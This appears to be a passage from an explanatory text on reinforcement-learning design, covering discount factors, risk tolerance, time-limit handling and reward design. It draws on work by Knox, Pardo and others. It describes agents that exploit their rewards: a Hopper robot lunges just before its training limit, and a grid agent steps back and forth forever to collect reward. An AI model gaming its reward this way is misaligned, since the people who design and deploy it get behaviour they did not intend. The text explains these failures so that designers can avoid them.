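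It's often easier to judge a risk than a discount factor. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked reward functions from published research on self-driving cars by looking at the crash risks they would favour. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Under the stricter one, that rate was about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

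Those calculations used undiscounted totals, so they reveal faults in the rewards, not in how the agents weighed time. But a designer can check a criterion the same way. For the machine, the two speeds are equally good when the risk of failure per fast step is (1 − γ)/(9γ).

| γ | Highest risk of permanent failure that the agent accepts for an extra 1 | Fast steps before a breakdown that outrank running carefully forever |
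|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 81 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 891 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 8,991 | 2,302 |

The last column compares two definite runs. With γ = 0.9, a machine that earns 10 for 22 steps and then breaks has a discounted total of 90.2, while one that earns 9 forever has a total of 90. Few owners would agree with that ranking, and they can object to it without knowing what a discount factor is. The table has no comparable row for the average. Maximising the average rules out any risk of permanent failure, however small, when a perfectly safe alternative exists, and some owners will find that too strict.

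### Delaying a harm

Another test is to offer the agent a benefit now and a harm later, and to increase the delay until the agent accepts. Suppose each fast step has a 1% chance of cracking a part, and the machine stops only when that part gives way later. An agent with γ = 0.99 runs carefully if the delay is short, but starts running fast once it reaches 218 steps. With γ = 0.999, the agent switches at about 4,500 steps. An agent that maximises the long-run average runs carefully however long the delay is.

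The designer can work out which criterion the agent is using by repeating the test with a larger harm. If each hundredfold increase in the harm adds about 90 steps to the delay required before the agent accepts it, the agent is discounting with γ of about 0.95, as in the earlier example. If the agent ignores everything beyond the same delay, however large the harm, it has a fixed cut-off. If it accepts any single harm at any delay but refuses one that keeps recurring, it is probably maximising the average.

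An agent that learned from experience may ignore a harm only because its training included nothing like it. The designer can first check this by making the harm immediate. If the agent still ignores it, the discount factor isn't the problem. The designer may also need to train a copy of the agent in a small test world that contains the delayed harm, so that the copy has experience of it.

### Running past the training length

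An agent meant to run forever usually trains in short episodes, and a program resets the world after each one. This gives it more varied experience, but the time limit can unintentionally become part of what the agent learns to maximise.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a common mistake in training agents on episodes with a time limit. Many learning methods estimate the value of a state by moving the estimate towards a target. After an ordinary step with reward r that leads to state s′, the target is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the current estimate of the value of s′. If the episode has really ended, no more rewards follow, so the target is just r. The mistake is to use r as the target when the episode has only reached its time limit. The agent then learns to value the state as if the task ended there, even though the real task would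 continue.

If the agent can't observe the time, cutting episodes off has an effect similar to lowering the discount factor. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent that stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps sees each step as having a 1/T chance of being the last. If it treats the cut-offs as endings, it therefore behaves as though its discount factor were γ(1 − 1/T). In the machine example with γ = 0.99, episodes of 10 steps lower this to 0.891, and the agent learns to run fast. Episodes of 14 steps or more avoid this, but even much longer episodes can shorten the horizon a designer intended. With γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon should be 10,000 steps, but episodes of 1,000 steps reduce it to about 900.

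An agent that can observe the time during training may learn a plan that fails once the time limit is removed. In a small problem called Last Moment, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump takes it into a trap, where it loses 1 at every step. If the episode ends after T steps, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, and an agent that knows the time learns to do this. If the limit applied only during training, the agent has learned to jump into a trap where it will keep losing 1 at every step indefinitely.

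The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Trained with a limit of 300 steps and information about how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. That is the right behaviour if the task lasts 300 steps, but it makes the robot fall, so it is wrong for a robot that has to keep going.

The remedy is to keep using r + γV(s′) when an episode reaches its time limit, and to use r alone only when the task itself has ended. Pardo and colleagues tried this on a small grid where one goal was worth 50 and another 20, with episodes of three steps. The ordinary agent always went for the nearest goal, while the corrected agent learned to go for the more valuable one from anywhere on the grid, even though it was often too far away to reach in a single episode. In another task, agents trained in 50-step episodes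 to push a cube to one target after another. Over 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the ordinary one. A corrected Hopper agent, trained on 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

These experiments are all simulations, but they are strong evidence that the handling of the limit was the cause, because the agents compared differed in little else. They also show why the designer should run a finished agent far beyond its training length. From a recording that stops at step 300, the designer can't tell whether the agent will keep hopping or is about to fall over.

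The long test should be a single run without resets. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reset can refill a resource, undo damage or rescue the agent from a bad position, and so hide the consequences of its earlier actions. A robot that slowly drains a battery it can't recharge will look fine if every episode begins with a full charge. The test also has to be long enough for rare failures to appear. If the risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 per step, a test of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of missing the failure. The test needs about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

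### Discount factors that nobody chose for their horizon

Knox and colleagues also recorded the discount factor and step length in ten papers on self-driving cars. Eight used γ = 0.99 (in one case, the paper's first author only suspected this value), one used 0.9 and one used 1. Among the papers that used 0.99, the known step lengths ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so the same discount factor meant looking ahead over very different lengths of time.

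| Length of a step | Effective horizon with γ = 0.99 | Weight of an event 10 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| 33 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds | 0.05 |
| 100 milliseconds | 10 seconds | 0.37 |
| 400 milliseconds | 40 seconds | 0.78 |
| 2 seconds | 200 seconds | 0.95 |

The paper with γ = 0.9 used steps of 100 milliseconds, which gives an effective horizon of one second. An event ten seconds away has a weight of about 0.00003.

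The needs of these driving tasks are unlikely to differ by a factor of sixty in just the way that leaves γ at 0.99. More likely, the researchers used a familiar value that worked. That isn't necessarily a mistake. Nine of the ten tasks were episodic, so their natural criterion is the undiscounted total, and Knox and colleagues treat the discount factor as an aid to learning. They don't show that any of these cars drove worse because of the choice of γ. The sample is also small and covers only research on simulated driving. Still, it shows that readers can't infer from the γ in a paper how much the researchers cared about the future.

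The same papers were unclear about time limits. At least three listed running out of time as a way for an episode to end. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the limits existed only to make training practical and that the programs handled them correctly, but they rarely had the information to check. One project discarded every drive that ran out of time instead of learning from it, which made its estimates somewhat optimistic.

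Later work suggests that this way of designing agents is widespread. Knox reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, adjusting it until the trained agent behaved well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that people can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings. The discount factor is normally one of those settings, so rewards tuned at γ = 0.99 may stop working when someone changes γ or the length of a step.

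Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each action by itself, although the algorithm maximises a sum over time. In one of Knox's examples, a designer wants an agent to reach a goal on a grid, and gives it 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Each score looks right by itself. But an agent next to the goal gets only 1 for finishing, and it can instead step back and forth forever, collecting 1 every second step. With discounting, stepping away is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.62. So an agent with γ = 0.5 walks to the goal, but one with γ = 0.99 never arrives. Knox's solution is to give the agent −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so that maximising the total minimises the number of steps.

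*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the habit of lowering γ to make training more stable makes it unclear whether γ describes the task or is just a parameter to tune.

A designer can keep the problem separate from the training settings by writing down the full problem before training: the rewards, the discount factor γ in the goal, the conditions under which the task really ends, and the length of a step. Any lower γ or time limit that the training program uses goes on a separate list. Only one of the ten driving papers stated all four parts of the problem. Knox and colleagues had to learn the missing details through correspondence with the researchers.
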